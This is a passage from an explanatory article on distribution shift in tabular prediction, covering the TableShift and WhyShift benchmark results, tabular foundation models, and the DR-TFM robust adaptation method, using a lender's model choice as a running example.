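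*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 prediction tasks and 19 methods. It ran 100 trials of each method and again selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training population. The table shows how much accuracy the best model from XGBoost or LightGBM, another tree ensemble, lost on some of the tasks. The median loss across all 15 tasks was 5.1 points.

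| Prediction | What changes | Accuracy lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A home-equity borrower repays | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| High level of lead in a child's blood | Household poverty | 5.1 |
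| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | 1.3 |

No method consistently beat the three tree ensembles in the study. Robust methods tended to have smaller gaps between training and deployment accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate on the training population. A small gap has little value by itself, since a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 79% is less accurate on both populations than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

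Methods for label shift didn't close the gaps either, and often reduced accuracy in both populations. These methods had no data from the new population, labelled or unlabelled. Lipton and colleagues' label-shift correction needs such data, so these results don't count against it.

The benchmarks seem to disagree about how well training accuracy predicts deployment accuracy. TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 across its tasks and methods, and recommends improving accuracy on the training population. In WhyShift, accuracy on the training data explained 84% of the variation in deployment accuracy when only the ages changed, but 19% for Puerto Rico and 4% for road accidents in Oregon. The results may differ partly because TableShift pools easy and hard tasks, and easy tasks tend to have high accuracy in both populations whatever the method. WhyShift's figures compare configurations on one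 task, as a developer does when choosing a model.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to training a separate model for each table. Developers train them in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. For a new task, the model takes the labelled training rows as context and predicts the labels of other rows without further training.

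In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks. The models generally did worse on the shifted data, losing 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC, though the paper also mentions a few slight improvements. These losses look small beside TableShift's, but AUC isn't affected by a change in label frequencies alone. On the home-equity task, for example, it measures how often a model correctly ranks a random repayer against a random defaulter. A bank that uses a fixed cut-off could still lose much more accuracy on this task, where the label frequencies change most. The study didn't test robust training.

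*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) adapts TabPFN-3, which weights each training row by its relevance to the new case. The predicted probability of default is the total weight on rows of people who defaulted. The paper's method, DR-TFM, changes these weights by training 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

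One version uses Group DRO without recorded groups by clustering the training rows within each label and treating the clusters as groups. A second version builds its set from the predictions TabPFN makes when given different subsets of the training data, and also allows small changes to the inputs.

In a simulation, two small groups together made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data. For a typical test case in one of these groups, the share of weight on training rows from the same group rose from 23% before adaptation to 56% after.

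On real data, Kim and colleagues measured accuracy in four groups, defined by the label and a yes-or-no attribute. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups and the worst group's accuracy. The first two columns of results cover five standard data sets, and the last two cover income models trained in one US state and used in another. GEORGE is an earlier method that also applies Group DRO to clusters.

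| Method | Group average, five data sets | Worst group, five data sets | Group average, new state | Worst group, new state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE | 72.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM, clusters | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
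| DR-TFM, subsets | 79.1% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of objective. When Kim and colleagues trained the same parameters with ERM, the worst group's accuracy on the five data sets was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% with Group DRO. Group DRO's advantage over ERM was also above 20 points when they trained nearly all the parameters. Similar adaptation helped four other foundation models, including the newer TabPFN-3.5.

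These averages give every group equal weight, however small, so they can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and a model correctly classifies 95% of repayers and 35% of defaulters. Its ordinary accuracy is 83%, but its average over the two labels is 65%. Lowering the cut-off for predicting default might make it correct for 72% of each group, which would raise the average to 72% and lower ordinary accuracy to 72%. Some of DR-TFM's gain may come from this kind of trade-off, because its groups are partly defined by the label. A lender would want to compare DR-TFM with a simple change of cut-off.

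The gains were also much smaller on income data. The cluster version raised the worst group's accuracy by 4.3 points on average within a state and by 4.2 points in a new state. When the training data came from Massachusetts, where TabPFN was already fairly accurate on the worst group, the cluster version lowered that group's accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% within Massachusetts and from 71.9% to 66.4% in Michigan.

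### Are the weak results the fault of the worst-case idea?

The choice of uncertainty set is one likely reason these methods do poorly. Methods such as CVaR and chi-square DRO reweight single cases, and Hu and colleagues' theorems imply that this does little to prepare a classifier for the conditional shifts that dominate WhyShift. Group DRO reweights groups instead, but WhyShift defined these by sex, or by hour for the traffic data. Mixing data from men and women in California, for example, doesn't reproduce the relation between education and income in Puerto Rico.

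The tuning rule is another explanation. Both benchmarks selected settings by average accuracy on data like the training data, and a method gives up some of that accuracy to become robust. If robust training had given the lender Model 2, the lender would still have chosen Model 1 under this rule. Kim and colleagues instead selected their models by accuracy in the worst estimated group, which is much closer to what their method minimises. DRO improved when Liu and colleagues tuned it on Puerto Rican data, which supports the tuning explanation. But target data improved the tree ensembles too, so better tuning wouldn't necessarily put DRO ahead.

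Comparisons with tree ensembles also confound the training objective with the model type, because the DRO methods in both benchmarks used neural networks. Isolating the effect of the worst-case objective requires training the same network with and without it, as Kim and colleagues did. TableShift did test some combinations of robust objectives with other networks designed for tables, and the initial results didn't change its overall findings.

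The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence against worst-case choice with a well-chosen set, but they do give good reason to doubt that applying a standard DRO method to tabular data will help. Even with a better training algorithm, a user who knows nothing about the coming shift has to choose between a small set that may not contain it and a large one that reduces accuracy.

### Collecting data instead

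In the Puerto Rico example, adding a missing feature made more difference than any choice of algorithm that Liu and colleagues describe. Including English proficiency raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and significantly improved all 22 methods, while XGBoost's accuracy in California barely changed. They conclude that collecting better data deserves more attention relative to designing new algorithms.

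Such data aren't always available, and even finding the feature took labelled cases from Puerto Rico. A lender might also face legal objections to using the feature. Cai and colleagues recommend diagnosing the shift first, because labelling new cases can cost far more than reweighting old ones. But their diagnosis also needs labelled cases from the new population.

For loans, the main obstacle is time. The 320 labelled loans that would let the lender choose between Models 1 and 2 may be cheap to collect, but their outcomes may not be known for years. Until then, Model 2 makes two more errors per hundred applicants than Model 1 if the mix stays the same, and five fewer if the third group's share doubles. If those are the only two possibilities and all errors are equally bad, Model 2 is better on average when the chance of doubling is above 2/7, or about 29%. A robust model can therefore be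 a reasonable choice until the first outcomes arrive, when the lender can reconsider it.
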